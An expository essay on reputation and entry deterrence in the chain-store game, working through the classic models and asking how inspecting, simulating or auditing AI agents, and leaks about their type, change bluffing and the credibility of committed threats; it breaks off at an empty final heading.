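# How transparency and simulation of AI agents change deterrence by reputation

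## How a reputation deters, and what an observer of an AI agent might learn

In game theory, a player's reputation is what the other players believe about some hidden fact that governs its behaviour. A player can use its reputation to deter challengers by carrying out a threat against one of them, even at a loss to itself, so that others who see this stay away. Much of the theory grew out of a dispute about predatory pricing, in which an established firm sells at a loss to hurt a newcomer. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines once used to undercut new rivals, though they concede that it is hard to tell whether anyone did this with future rivals in mind. Many economists thought such price wars irrational, because the loss is certain and a rival who knows that the low prices are temporary can wait for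 them to end. Milgrom and Roberts reply that the loss helps to deter other potential rivals who are watching, but only while they are unsure what kind of firm they are watching. If they all know that the firm dislikes price wars and fights only to impress them, the fight won't deter them.

A challenger is uncertain how a firm or a person will respond because it cannot observe how they make decisions. AI agents may be different. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that source code determines what an AI agent does, so somebody else can sometimes predict its behaviour reliably by reading the code or running a copy in a simulated environment. If a challenger can do this before deciding whether to challenge, one premise of the usual account of reputation no longer holds. How much of the account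 still applies depends on exactly what the challenger learns, which is easier to see in a game with definite payoffs.

### The chain-store game

An incumbent, say a chain of shops, has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one possible competitor, the entrant, which either enters the market or stays out. If the entrant enters, the incumbent either fights (starts a price war) or yields (shares the market). The entrants decide one at a time, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns.

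| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent yields | 1 | 0 |

These payoffs are a special case of those in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), with the entrant's doubled to give whole numbers. The incumbent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all the towns, so it can earn at most 40.

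With a single town, once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 if it fights and 0 if it yields, so it yields. The entrant can work this out, and enters. The game also has a second Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In this one, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant, expecting this, stays out. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because no entry occurs. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would drop the threat and yield.

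Requiring subgame perfection rules out such equilibria. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point on. A set of plans is subgame perfect if the plans form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never reach by following the plans. After entry in the one-town game, all that remains is a single choice by the incumbent. Fighting is the worse option for the incumbent, so only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect.

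In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that under subgame perfection the incumbent can't deter entry even with 20 towns, although a fight costs it 1 and scaring off just one later entrant would bring in 2. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the incumbent yields and the 20th entrant enters, whatever happened earlier. In the 19th town a fight could pay only by changing what happens in the 20th, which it can't, so the incumbent yields and the 19th entrant enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every entrant therefore enters, and the incumbent yields 20 times and earns 0.

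Selten did not believe that sensible people would play this way, which is why the result is called the chain-store paradox. Wolitzky (2024) illustrates the problem in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lectures, by asking what the 101st of 1,000 entrants should do if the incumbent fought each of the first 100. According to backward induction, it should enter because the incumbent will yield, but that prediction has just been wrong 100 times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to common knowledge: everyone in Selten's game knows that yielding is the incumbent's best reply, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An entrant this certain would still expect the incumbent to yield, however many fights it had seen.

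### One chance in a hundred

Both 1982 papers fixed this problem by making the entrants slightly unsure about the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent is one of two types. The normal type has the payoffs in the table and fights only when it gains by fighting. The tough type always fights. The incumbent knows its own type, but the entrants don't, and at the start they give the tough type a probability of 1%. That probability, which changes with events, is the incumbent's reputation.

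The two papers define toughness differently, and the difference will matter for AI agents, even though the two kinds of tough firm look identical from outside. Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent has unusual goals and prefers fighting to yielding, even in a single town. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the entrants instead suspect that the firm follows a simple rule of behaving the same way in similar circumstances.

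Reasoning backward again from the last entrant, a normal incumbent yields to that entrant. An entrant who gives probability p to the tough type expects a payoff of −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, from entering. This is positive when p is below one half, which is the last entrant's cutoff. For other payoffs, *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) gives the cutoff as k/(c + k), where k is the entrant's gain if the incumbent yields and c is its loss if the incumbent fights.

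With two entrants left, the normal incumbent may gain from fighting. If it yields now, it shows that it is normal, the last entrant comes in, and it earns 0 from there on. If it fights, it loses 1 now but may earn 2 from the last town. When its reputation is already above one half, it fights for certain. Below one half, neither always fighting nor never fighting works. If it always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight, so the reputation would stay below one half, the last entrant would enter, and the incumbent would have lost 1 for no gain. If it never fought, any fight would prove toughness and deter the last entrant, so a normal incumbent would want to fight.

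So the incumbent randomises, fighting just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly one half. At that reputation, the last entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. Fighting is then worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, the same as yielding, so the incumbent is willing to randomise.

The same step works at any distance from the end. Let c be the cutoff for the next entrant in line, and suppose the incumbent's reputation p is below c. A fight has to raise the reputation from p to c. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight, counting both types, so that total chance must be p/c. The present entrant stays out if this chance is more than 1/2, which means p is greater than c/2. Each step back from the end therefore halves the cutoff. With n entrants left, including the one about to choose, the cutoff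 is (1/2)^n, which is 50% for the last entrant, then 25%, 12.5%, 6.3%, 3.1%, 1.6% and 0.8%.

If there are 20 entrants and the incumbent starts with a reputation of 1%, the first 14 entrants stay out. When the 14th decides, seven entrants are left, including itself, and its cutoff of 0.8% is below 1%. If any of the first 13 had entered, a normal incumbent would certainly have fought. The 14th would have faced a fight with probability 64%. The 15th faces one with probability 32%, so it enters.

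The normal incumbent fights the 15th entrant with probability 31%. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1 in 32, which leaves the 16th entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. If the 16th enters too, the incumbent fights with probability 48%, and fighting again would raise its reputation to 1 in 16. Once it yields, all the remaining entrants come in. If it keeps fighting until the 20th town, it yields there. On average, it earns nothing from the last six towns and 28 from the first 14, compared with a total of 0 when there was no doubt about its type.

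Nobody enters and nobody fights in those 14 towns, so the entrants learn nothing and the reputation stays at 1%. Although the entrants are 99% sure that they face a normal incumbent, they stay out because they can see that a normal incumbent would bluff by acting as a tough one would. The 1% chance that the incumbent really is tough matters because without it, a normal incumbent would have no tough type to pass for.

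In a long game, the size of the doubt matters little. With 20 towns and an initial doubt of one in a thousand, 11 entrants stay out. At one in a million, only the first does. But the number of entrants who come in near the end does not grow with the length of the game, so with 1,000 towns and the same doubt of one in a million, 981 stay out. Selten's result holds when the doubt is exactly zero, but almost any positive doubt overturns it if the game is long.

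The incumbent's patience matters more. So far it has valued a payoff in the last town as highly as one today, but Kreps and Wilson also consider an incumbent that discounts the future. In the running example, as long as the incumbent values next period's payoff at more than half of today's, the cutoffs stay the same and only the probability that an indifferent entrant stays out changes. If it values next period's payoff at less than a third of today's, even permanent deterrence is worth less than what it loses by fighting once. A normal incumbent then yields at once, and any entrant whose doubt is below one half enters.

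Kreps and Wilson themselves raise a fair objection, which is that the result depends on how the game is set up. In their game, one act of yielding destroys a reputation for good, and they allow that this fragility is part of what makes the reputation so powerful. They also suspect that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and they say that game theory offers no help in choosing it. In Wolitzky's simple illustration, adding a small chance that the incumbent is a type that always yields changes nothing, because the result depends specifically on doubt about toughness.

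### What a patient incumbent can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, largely answered that objection. They looked for the lowest payoff a long-lived player could end up with, rather than trying to work out exactly how everyone plays. In their setting, the long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once and see everything that went before.

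A player's commitment payoff, also called its Stackelberg payoff, is what it would earn if it could bind itself first to an action of its choice and the other side saw this and responded. In the chain-store game, the best action to commit to is fighting, and the commitment payoff is 2 per town. The theorem is that if opponents give any positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes the best action to commit to, then a sufficiently patient player earns at least nearly its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. This holds even if opponents also consider many other types possible.

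Applied to the running example, Wolitzky's version of the proof starts with an incumbent that fights every entrant. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. When the incumbent fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is the tough type. Starting from 1%, that probability can double six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. So at most six entrants ever come in, whatever else they believe. With 1,000 towns, the incumbent gets −1 in at most six towns and 2 in each of the others, which totals at least 1,982 out of a possible 2,000. A normal incumbent could always choose to play this way, so no equilibrium can give it less.

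Levine and Fudenberg prove the result for games in which both sides move at once. They note that it needs changing for other games, because different plans may then look the same to an observer. In the chain-store game, nobody learns whether the incumbent would have fought an entrant who stayed out. This doesn't harm the incumbent, which already gets 2 whenever its plan stays hidden. It would hurt a seller trying to build a reputation for quality, because customers who never buy don't learn how good the product is.

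Wolitzky adds that constant fighting need not convince observers that the incumbent is the tough type. It deters them if it convinces them that the incumbent will fight the next time. A record of past behaviour is therefore evidence about future behaviour, but it can leave the incumbent's type uncertain. Inspecting an AI agent may provide a quite different kind of evidence.

### Type, rule and action

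An observer could learn at least three things about an agent: its type, its decision rule and the particular action it takes. Discussions of transparency often conflate them. The type is the hidden fact that determines how the agent behaves. For an AI agent, this could be the goals it acquired in training, which correspond to toughness in Kreps and Wilson's model, or an instruction someone wrote into it, which is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model. The decision rule specifies what the agent does in each situation it could face, and with what probabilities. The action is what it does this time, after any random draw.

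Knowing one of these does not always reveal the others. A normal incumbent fights the third entrant if the entrants are unsure of its type and yields if they are sure, so the same type can follow two different rules, depending on what the entrants know. When the entrants are unsure, normal and tough incumbents respond to the third entrant in exactly the same way, so an observer can't infer the type from that part of the rule.

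Reading an agent's code is the most direct way to learn its type, if the code is readable. Someone who reads a ten-line program containing an instruction to fight whenever entry occurs learns both the type and the rule. A large neural network is harder to read. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its response to every input, but an observer can have all of these billions of numbers without knowing what goals they amount to. How much the observer learns about the type depends on how well anyone can interpret the weights.

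Observers often have less access than that. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know little more than which company or model family it comes from. They describe transparency as a map from the program a player submits to the other side's belief about it. With full transparency, the belief identifies exactly that program. With none, the belief is the same whatever the player submits, and the players are playing the ordinary game. Most real cases fall somewhere between. For instance, an entrant that can identify only the incumbent's maker would have to start from the share of that maker's agents that fight regardless. The reputation would then belong to the product line, and one agent's yielding could make the maker's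 other agents less able to deter entrants.

Querying a copy of an agent reveals its decision rule one situation at a time. The questioner sets up a case, watches what the copy does, and repeats the case if the copy's behaviour varies. Enough repetitions give a fair estimate of the probability of each action, but only for that case. Kovařík and colleagues study an idealised form of this, which they call mixed-strategy simulation, where the simulator pays a fee to learn the agent's exact probabilities but not which action the agent will end up taking.

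To learn which action an agent will take, an observer needs an exact simulation that reproduces the agent's random draws as well as its code. Kovařík and colleagues call this pure-strategy simulation and doubt that it will often be available, because an agent may have a source of randomness that outsiders can't predict. For example, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs.

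They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Against a robot that picks each move with probability one third, an opponent who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage, but one who knows the draw wins every game. If the robot's owner instead makes the random choice beforehand and sends a robot that can only play rock, either kind of simulation reveals its move. Randomness therefore protects an agent from an observer who knows its rule only if the agent itself makes the random choice after it is sent.

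In the chain-store game, an incumbent can gain by publishing its rule while keeping its random draws secret. If its rule, fixed in advance, is to fight with probability 60%, an entrant that can see only the rule expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from entering. It stays out, and the incumbent earns 2. An entrant that can also see the draw enters the 40% of the time when the incumbent is going to yield, which lowers the incumbent's average to 1.2.

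### Why one discovery ends a bluff and another backs a threat

Suppose now that everyone learns that the incumbent is normal, in the sense that its goals are those in the payoff table and nothing stops it from acting on them. The doubt that held off the first 14 entrants has gone, and Selten's induction comes back in full. Dilmé and Kolb prove the general statement: an incumbent whose reputation has dropped to zero faces entry in every remaining period, yields every time, and earns nothing more. With the running payoffs that is a fall from 28 to 0. (Vaguer leaks about the type can do less damage.)

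An observer can tell a normal incumbent from a tough one without examining its goals, by putting a few well-chosen queries to a copy. Copies of both types fight the third entrant, but the normal one yields to the 20th, when no later entrants are left to watch. An examiner who tests only the agent's response to the present challenge can therefore predict that response correctly without learning that it is a bluff.

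Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that a reputation can survive even when every entrant knows the truth, if they don't know that the others know it too. Suppose only the third entrant has read the incumbent's weights and found it to be normal. If the third entrant comes in and the incumbent yields, the incumbent can no longer deter the next 11 entrants, whose staying out would have brought it 22. Fighting loses it only 1, so it fights. The third entrant can foresee this, so it stays out even though it knows the incumbent isn't tough. Much the same can happen when every entrant has read the weights privately but none is sure that the others have. For AI agents, this suggests that publishing an audit and letting observers inspect the weights privately could have very different effects on deterrence, even if both reveal the same facts.

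Learning that an agent's rule is fixed has the opposite effect. Suppose an incumbent has normal goals but runs on a program that fights every entry, and neither the incumbent nor its owner can alter the program once an entrant has come in. An entrant that has verified this expects −1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it doesn't enter, even if it has never seen a fight and has no doubt that the incumbent's goals are normal. The threat works even in a game with one town and no later entrants, where reputation helps a normal incumbent only if the entrant already thinks it at least 50% likely to be tough. Over 20 towns, the incumbent with the fixed program earns the full 40, including payoffs from the last six towns, where bluffing earned nothing on average.

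The fixed program removes the decision after entry that made the threat not credible. Without the program, the incumbent would choose between fighting for a payoff of −1 and not fighting for a payoff of 0, and a normal incumbent would choose 0. With the program, the plan that Selten's argument rejected, to fight any entry and so face none, is consistent with subgame perfection because the incumbent chose it earlier, when doing so was in its interest.

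If the program isn't fixed and the owner can replace it after entry, the owner is the real incumbent, the owner's goals are normal, and the program shows only what the owner currently intends. Two careful entrants could therefore examine the same agent and disagree about whether to enter. One might prepare to enter because nothing in the goals makes a fight worthwhile, while the other stays out because the program fights. Which one is mistaken depends on whether anyone can still change the program after entry.

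## What happens to a reputation when information about the type leaks out

Once everyone knows that the incumbent is normal, it can't rebuild its reputation by fighting. As Dilmé and Kolb show with Bayes' rule, entrants who assign zero probability to the tough type will attribute any later fight to a normal incumbent, so the next entrant still enters.

Disclosure can weaken deterrence even before the type is published. Suppose everyone knows from the start that an auditor will publish the incumbent's type after the tenth of the 20 towns. A normal incumbent will then earn nothing in the last ten towns, whatever it does in the first ten, so it plays as if the game ended at the tenth. Starting from a reputation of 1%, it deters the first four entrants instead of the first 14, and earns 8 on average instead of 28.

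### A leak that could come at any time

The incumbent's type may become public at a time nobody knows in advance. Suppose this happens with probability q at the end of each period, after the entrant and the incumbent have acted. The back-of-the-envelope calculation below, which is not a published result, estimates how large q can be for a reputation to survive.

Let v be what the incumbent earns from one deterred entry, and let d be its discount factor, meaning the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 next period. The best a fight can do is to keep every later entrant out until the leak. The next entrant stays out if no leak comes first, which is worth d(1 − q)v. The one after that stays out if two periods pass without a leak, which is worth d²(1 − q)²v, and so on. Over a long horizon these terms add up to

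d(1 − q)v / (1 − d(1 − q)).

For a very patient incumbent, d is close to 1 and the total is close to (1 − q)v/q. In the running example, v is 2 and a fight costs 1, so fighting can pay only if 2(1 − q)/q is at least 1, which means q is at most 2/3. The incumbent may have reason to fight even when its type will probably leak before the next entrant decides, because a fight costs half of what one deterred entry brings in and so needs to deter only half an entrant on average.

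The formula gives the most that a fight could earn and also the point where deterrence breaks down. If the leak is equally likely for both types, the entrants learn nothing from the absence of a leak. A normal incumbent earns nothing once its type is known, so it behaves as it would with no leak and a discount factor of d(1 − q), and the earlier results for an impatient incumbent apply. If the incumbent is otherwise perfectly patient, the entrants' cutoffs don't change while q is below one half. With q at 10%, the first 14 entrants still stay out unless the type leaks. But it often leaks before all 14 have had their turn, and the incumbent's expected payoff falls from 28 to about 15. With q at 50%, it falls to about 4.

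### A little evidence in every period

Outsiders might also learn an agent's type gradually, from inconclusive evidence. Dilmé and Kolb study this case. At the end of each period in their model, everyone sees a public signal whose distribution depends on the incumbent's type but not on its actions. For example, the signal might be a number drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 if the incumbent is tough and on 0 if it is normal, with an independent draw each period. Either type can produce any value, so no single signal proves the incumbent's type, but a long enough series makes it almost certain.

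Entrants update their belief about the incumbent's type twice each period, first on the incumbent's action and then on the signal. In equilibrium, each period has two reputation cutoffs, one for fighting and one for entry. A normal incumbent always fights entry if its reputation is at or above the fighting cutoff. Below that cutoff, it randomises so that a fight raises its reputation to exactly the fighting cutoff. The entrant comes in if the incumbent's reputation is below the entry cutoff, which is lower than the fighting cutoff and is half of it in the running example. Every equilibrium has the same cutoffs.

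Both cutoffs rise as the end approaches. With fewer towns left, a reputation is worth less, so a fight has to leave the incumbent with a higher reputation to be worth the loss. A fight is such strong evidence of toughness only if normal incumbents fight less often, which makes entry more attractive.

Without signals, the entry cutoff halves with each step back from the end, so in a long enough game it starts below any initial reputation. With signals, it may stop falling. Dilmé and Kolb use the term "full deterrence" for the case where the cutoff in the opening periods still goes to zero as the game gets longer. In that case, for any initial reputation, however small, and any fixed number of opening towns, entry in those towns is very unlikely if the game is long enough. If the cutoff levels off above zero, an incumbent whose initial reputation is below that level faces entry in the first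 town, no matter how long the game is. A normal incumbent that starts above that level still faces entry in nearly all the towns of a very long game.

Which of these happens depends on how much the incumbent loses by fighting. Dilmé and Kolb show that there is full deterrence exactly when this loss is at or below a certain threshold. The threshold is higher if the incumbent is more patient, if it gains more from each deterred entry, or if entrants lose more from a fight. But it stays finite however patient the incumbent is, because a normal incumbent can't deter everyone forever while signals keep arriving. After a fight, it can expect to keep out only a limited number of entrants before the evidence wears its reputation down again. A more patient incumbent values those later payoffs more, but its patience doesn't slow the signals, so the value of fighting stays bounded. The value of deterring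 everyone forever, v/(1 − d), would instead grow without limit as d approaches 1.

### How long a fight keeps entrants away

Calculating that limited number requires a measure of how fast the evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of the odds that the incumbent is tough rather than normal. Each signal multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability under the tough type to its probability under the normal type. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal adds to or subtracts from the log odds. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount by which a signal lowers the log odds when the incumbent is normal. It is zero if both types produce each signal with the same probability, and it grows as the two types' signals become easier to tell apart.

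Suppose each signal is either "tough" or "normal" and matches the incumbent's true type 60% of the time. If the incumbent is normal, 60% of signals divide the odds that it is tough by 1.5, and the other 40% multiply them by 1.5. The log odds fall by an average of (0.6 − 0.4) × log 1.5, or about 0.08 per signal, using natural logarithms.

A fight lifts the incumbent's reputation to the fighting cutoff, which is twice the entry cutoff. When both are small, doubling the probability doubles the odds, so the fight puts the reputation log 2, or about 0.69, above the point where entrants start to come in. The signals then bring it down. By a standard result called Wald's equation, the average total fall equals the average fall per signal times the average number of signals. The average number of signals before the reputation reaches the entry cutoff is therefore

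(0.69 + overshoot) / divergence.

The overshoot arises because the last signal usually moves the reputation some way past the cutoff. The first signal arrives before the next entrant decides, so a fight deters one fewer entrant than there are signals.

This number determines which of the two outcomes occurs. If the cutoffs levelled off above zero, the incumbent would be randomising there, so the gain from a fight would have to equal the loss from it exactly. The gap between the two cutoffs, measured in log odds, is always more than 0.69 and approaches 0.69 only as the cutoffs approach zero. If the gain from a fight exceeds the loss even at a gap of 0.69, the two cannot balance at any level, and the cutoffs keep falling towards zero as the game gets longer.

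In the running example, as with the sudden leak, a fight must deter at least half an entrant on average to be worthwhile for a patient incumbent. This requires the reputation to last an average of at least 1.5 signals. Ignoring the overshoot, which only helps the incumbent, 0.69 divided by the divergence must be at least 1.5, so full deterrence survives if the divergence is at most about 0.46. If the signals follow bell curves with means one apart and standard deviation σ, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), so σ must be at least about 1.04. At that threshold, someone who initially thought both types equally likely could guess the type correctly from one signal about 68% of the time. A reputation can therefore survive quite informative leaks when fights cost as little as they do here.

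The true limit is somewhat higher than 0.46 because of the overshoot. Dilmé and Kolb also give a condition that guarantees full deterrence fails. With the running payoffs, this condition holds once the standard deviation is below about 0.45. At that level, a guess from one signal would be right about 87% of the time.

In the paper's own numerical example, fights are much more expensive, each costing five times what a deterred entry brings in. The discount factor is 0.95, and the signals have a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes them less informative than the ones just described. Permanent deterrence would be worth 19 to this incumbent, far more than the 5 that a fight costs. But the divergence is 0.222, just above the 0.219 at which the paper's condition for failure is met. On average, a fight deters fewer than five further entrants, each worth 1, so it doesn't repay its cost. In the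 running example, the same signals would leave full deterrence intact if the incumbent were patient enough.

Leaked information can sometimes help the incumbent. When Dilmé and Kolb make the signals very noisy, with a standard deviation of 30, the incumbent can do better at some reputations than it would with no signals. This is because, without signals, its payoff jumps at certain reputations. In the running example, a reputation just under 1.6% is barely too low to deter the 15th entrant, so a small random increase would raise the incumbent's payoff by 2. An incumbent just above 1.6% could lose that gain through a small random decrease, so it would prefer no signals.

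More detailed signals can also help the incumbent, at least if it is impatient. For example, suppose an audit has only two results, pass and fail, and any failure takes the reputation below the entry cutoff. If the auditor starts to distinguish mild failures from serious ones, the entrants learn more, but a mild failure may now leave the reputation above the cutoff. The incumbent is then less likely to face entry in the next town. Sufficiently informative signals, however, always hurt a normal incumbent. In the limit, it deters entrants only if its reputation is already above one half, as in a game with a single town.

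### Guarantees in games without a last town

Dilmé and Kolb build on two earlier papers in which the incumbent and the entrants play an endless game and move at the same time. Wiseman (2009), in *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, showed that if the signals are noisy enough, a patient normal incumbent earns more than its minmax payoff in any equilibrium. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it, which here is 0. The result holds even though the signals eventually reveal the incumbent's type, and even if the incumbent can't see them.

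*Reputation in the Presence of Noisy Exogenous Learning* (Hu, 2013) extended the result to many other games and gave a higher guarantee. In Levine and Fudenberg's argument, a fight that surprises the entrants at least doubles the incumbent's reputation, so only a few entrants ever come in. That argument no longer works because the signals bring the reputation back down between surprises, and the entrants can be surprised again and again.

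Hu instead calculates a limit on how often entry can happen. If the incumbent fights every entry, each entry raises the log odds by at least 0.69, while each period's signal lowers them on average by the divergence. Entrants come in only when the reputation is at or below one half, so over time the increases can't total much more than the decreases. The long-run share of periods with entry is therefore at most the divergence divided by 0.69, or about 12% when signals are right 60% of the time. The incumbent loses 1 in those periods and gains 2 in the rest, so it averages at least about 1.65 per period.

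Hu's version of the chain-store game includes the running payoffs as a special case, so the two guarantees are easy to compare. Both guarantees apply to a very patient incumbent.

| How often a signal points to the true type | Wiseman's guarantee per period | Hu's guarantee per period |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| 70% | none | 0.53 |

The initial reputation doesn't appear in the table because it affects only the incumbent's early losses, which hardly matter to a patient incumbent. The signals never stop, so their effect remains. According to Hu, an incumbent that could imitate several types would choose the one whose behaviour is most profitable if nothing leaked, but with leaks it may do better to imitate a less profitable type that is hard to distinguish from its own using the signals.

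With the running payoffs, Hu's guarantee ends at a divergence of 0.46, the same figure as in Dilmé and Kolb's condition for full deterrence. Below that figure, Hu's result guarantees the incumbent something between 0 and 2 per period, whereas Dilmé and Kolb find that a patient enough incumbent gets almost the full 2 if the game is long enough.

The difference comes partly from whether the game has a known end. Dilmé and Kolb point out that if their game had no last town, full deterrence would be one possible equilibrium whatever the signals revealed, because even an incumbent known to be normal could deter entry if everyone expected a single failure to fight to bring in all later entrants. The claim that disclosure destroys deterrence therefore depends on the game having a known end.

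None of these three papers' results covers the sudden leak described earlier. If a signal can occur only when the incumbent is normal, the divergence is infinite, however rare the signal is, and Hu, Dilmé and Kolb all exclude such cases. Yet in the running example, deterrence can survive when the probability of a conclusive leak is as high as 2/3 per period. For evidence that is rare but decisive, such as a published set of instructions, the probability of the leak is a better guide than the divergence.

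### When observers see only part of the record

In the models so far, entrants see every earlier fight for free. In Liu (2011), *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, customers must pay to look up a firm's past behaviour, which is different from paying to learn what an agent will do now. The firm is either good or opportunistic. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is further back than any customer will pay to look, then exploits its customers and starts again. An earlier version of the paper, Liu (2006), finds that customers randomise how much of the record they buy. If they all checked thoroughly, they would find no lapses because the firm would never risk one, and if none of them checked, an opportunistic firm would never behave well.

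In the chain-store game, a single act of yielding permanently ruins the incumbent's reputation. Liu's result suggests that where looking up the record is costly, an incumbent could recover by fighting until the time it yielded was too far back for entrants to check. Hu (2016), in *Essays on Reputations and Dynamic Games*, finds a similar cycle of losing and rebuilding reputation among sellers whose ratings record good outcomes more reliably than bad ones, as eBay feedback scores do.

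A short record can protect a player even when others know its type. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), new customers see only the seller's last few periods, and they gradually come to trust an opportunistic seller even though they know it is opportunistic. Each customer only needs the seller to behave well today, so it can buy safely if it expects the seller to wait and exploit a later customer. The same logic protected the incumbent when only the third entrant had read its weights.

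Hiding the record can also hurt the player who wants a reputation. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) studies buyers who see all earlier buyers' choices but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. In some equilibria, even a very patient seller earns no more than it would in its worst equilibrium if the game were played only once, because buyers copy one another and learn too slowly that the seller behaves well. An agent that wants to bluff therefore needs the public to know a lot about its behaviour while knowing little about its type.

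### Do queries to a copy count as independent signals?

Wiseman and Hu derive their guarantees, and Dilmé and Kolb their thresholds, by assuming that each period brings one new piece of evidence, independent of the earlier ones given the type. Someone with a copy of an AI agent can collect evidence very differently.

Observers can collect many signals about an agent's type between one entry decision and the next. The divergences of independent signals add up, so five queries have five times the effect of one. If each query points to the true type 60% of the time and everyone sees the answers, Hu's guarantee in the running example still holds with five queries per period but not with six. If an observer can run thousands of useful queries overnight, the type is close to fully disclosed, however noisy each answer is.

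The questioner also chooses what to ask. A single question about the 20th entrant may reveal the type, while asking about the third reveals nothing, even if the question is repeated a million times. A fixed divergence per period therefore describes news that arrives unprompted, such as press reports or occasional incidents, better than an examination by someone who knows which questions separate the types.

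Repeated queries may also share a flaw. Suppose an audit gives the right answer for 60% of agents and the wrong answer for the rest, however often it is repeated. A hundred independent, equally accurate signals would typically cut the odds entrants put on a normal incumbent being tough by a factor of about 3,000. A hundred runs of this audit give no more information than one, and an unfavourable result lowers a reputation of 1% only to about 0.67%. The incumbent then deters the first 13 entrants instead of the first 14. In a long game, the incumbent loses only a few towns to a limited amount of leakage, because permanently wearing down a reputation takes an unending supply of new evidence.

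The incumbent also may not know what its copies have revealed. The guarantees of Wiseman and Hu still hold in that case, as long as each entrant sees all the earlier signals. Dilmé and Kolb's exact cutoffs do not carry over, because the value of fighting now depends on what the incumbent believes the entrant has seen. Dilmé and Kolb are studying that case separately.

Entrants must also know how a tough agent would answer, and if such agents are rare they may never have met one. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) considers observers who get this slightly wrong. In Vong's example, a firm's customers are satisfied 90% of the time if it works hard and 50% of the time if it doesn't, but they believe that a truly committed firm would satisfy them 91% of the time. A normal firm can't reach 91% however hard it works, so a long run of 90% slowly counts against it. Vong concludes that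 any error of this kind, however small, removes the whole benefit of reputation. A patient firm in the example would earn at most 1.75 per period, as if its customers knew its type, instead of nearly 2.

That conclusion looks too strong. The customers' error has the same effect as a leak with a divergence of about 0.0006 per period. Applying Hu's way of counting surprises to the same firm still gives a guarantee of about 1.99. A small error wears the reputation down but should cause only a small loss.

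An AI agent's type can also change, because its developer can retrain or replace it. Observers then learn less about the present version from an older version's answers, which slows the erosion of its reputation, but they also learn less from the older version's fights. *Reputation and impermanent types* (Wiseman, 2008) analyses a chain-store game where the incumbent switches at random between tough and weak. The incumbent can sustain a reputation for toughness only if each type lasts long enough on average, and even then stretches of entry alternate with stretches of deterrence.

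## When a visible design replaces a record of fighting

A bluffing incumbent deters entrants by keeping them unsure of its type. An agent whose design visibly binds it to fight any entry deters them without that uncertainty, so the incumbent earns the full commitment payoff of 2 even in a single town with no history.

### An entrant that may not see the design

Entrants won't always get a look. Suppose the entrant sees the incumbent's design with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. It stays out if it sees a fighting design. If it sees nothing, assume for now that it takes the incumbent for a normal one and enters. The agent then fights, because it has no choice, and the incumbent loses 1. The expected payoff from installing the design is

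2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

while an incumbent that installs nothing gets 0. Installing the design therefore pays if p is above 1/3.

For other payoffs, let v be what the incumbent earns from a deterred entry and x what it loses in a fight. Installing the design brings in pv − (1 − p)x, which is positive if p exceeds x/(v + x). The more a fight costs the incumbent, the more reliably entrants have to see the design. In Dilmé and Kolb's numerical example, a fight costs five times what a deterred entry brings in, so p would have to exceed 5/6. If a fight cost a hundred times what a deterred entry brings in, p would have to exceed 99%. The requirement is weaker in a series of towns, because fighting an entrant that didn't see the design also warns later entrants.

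An entrant that expects incumbents to install the fighting design stays out even when it can't see whether they have. Installing the design is then the incumbent's best choice at any p above zero, because an incumbent without it would face entry whenever the entrant did look. So when p is below 1/3, two outcomes are possible, depending on what entrants expect. Either no incumbent installs the design and every entrant comes in, or every incumbent installs it and every entrant stays out. When p is above 1/3, the outcome without fighting designs is unstable, because a single incumbent gains by installing one even though entrants don't expect it.

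A bound agent fights only entrants that didn't see its design. It could avoid those fights too if it knew which entrants had inspected it. Its owner could then bind it to fight entrants that had looked and yield to the rest. Entrants that had looked would stay out, and the incumbent would earn 2p, which is positive however small p is. A developer that lets outsiders inspect its agents only through its own website would have the access logs to do this. But an entrant would get 0 if it looked and 1 if it didn't, so entrants would soon learn not to look, or to look in secret.

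### Sending someone else to fight

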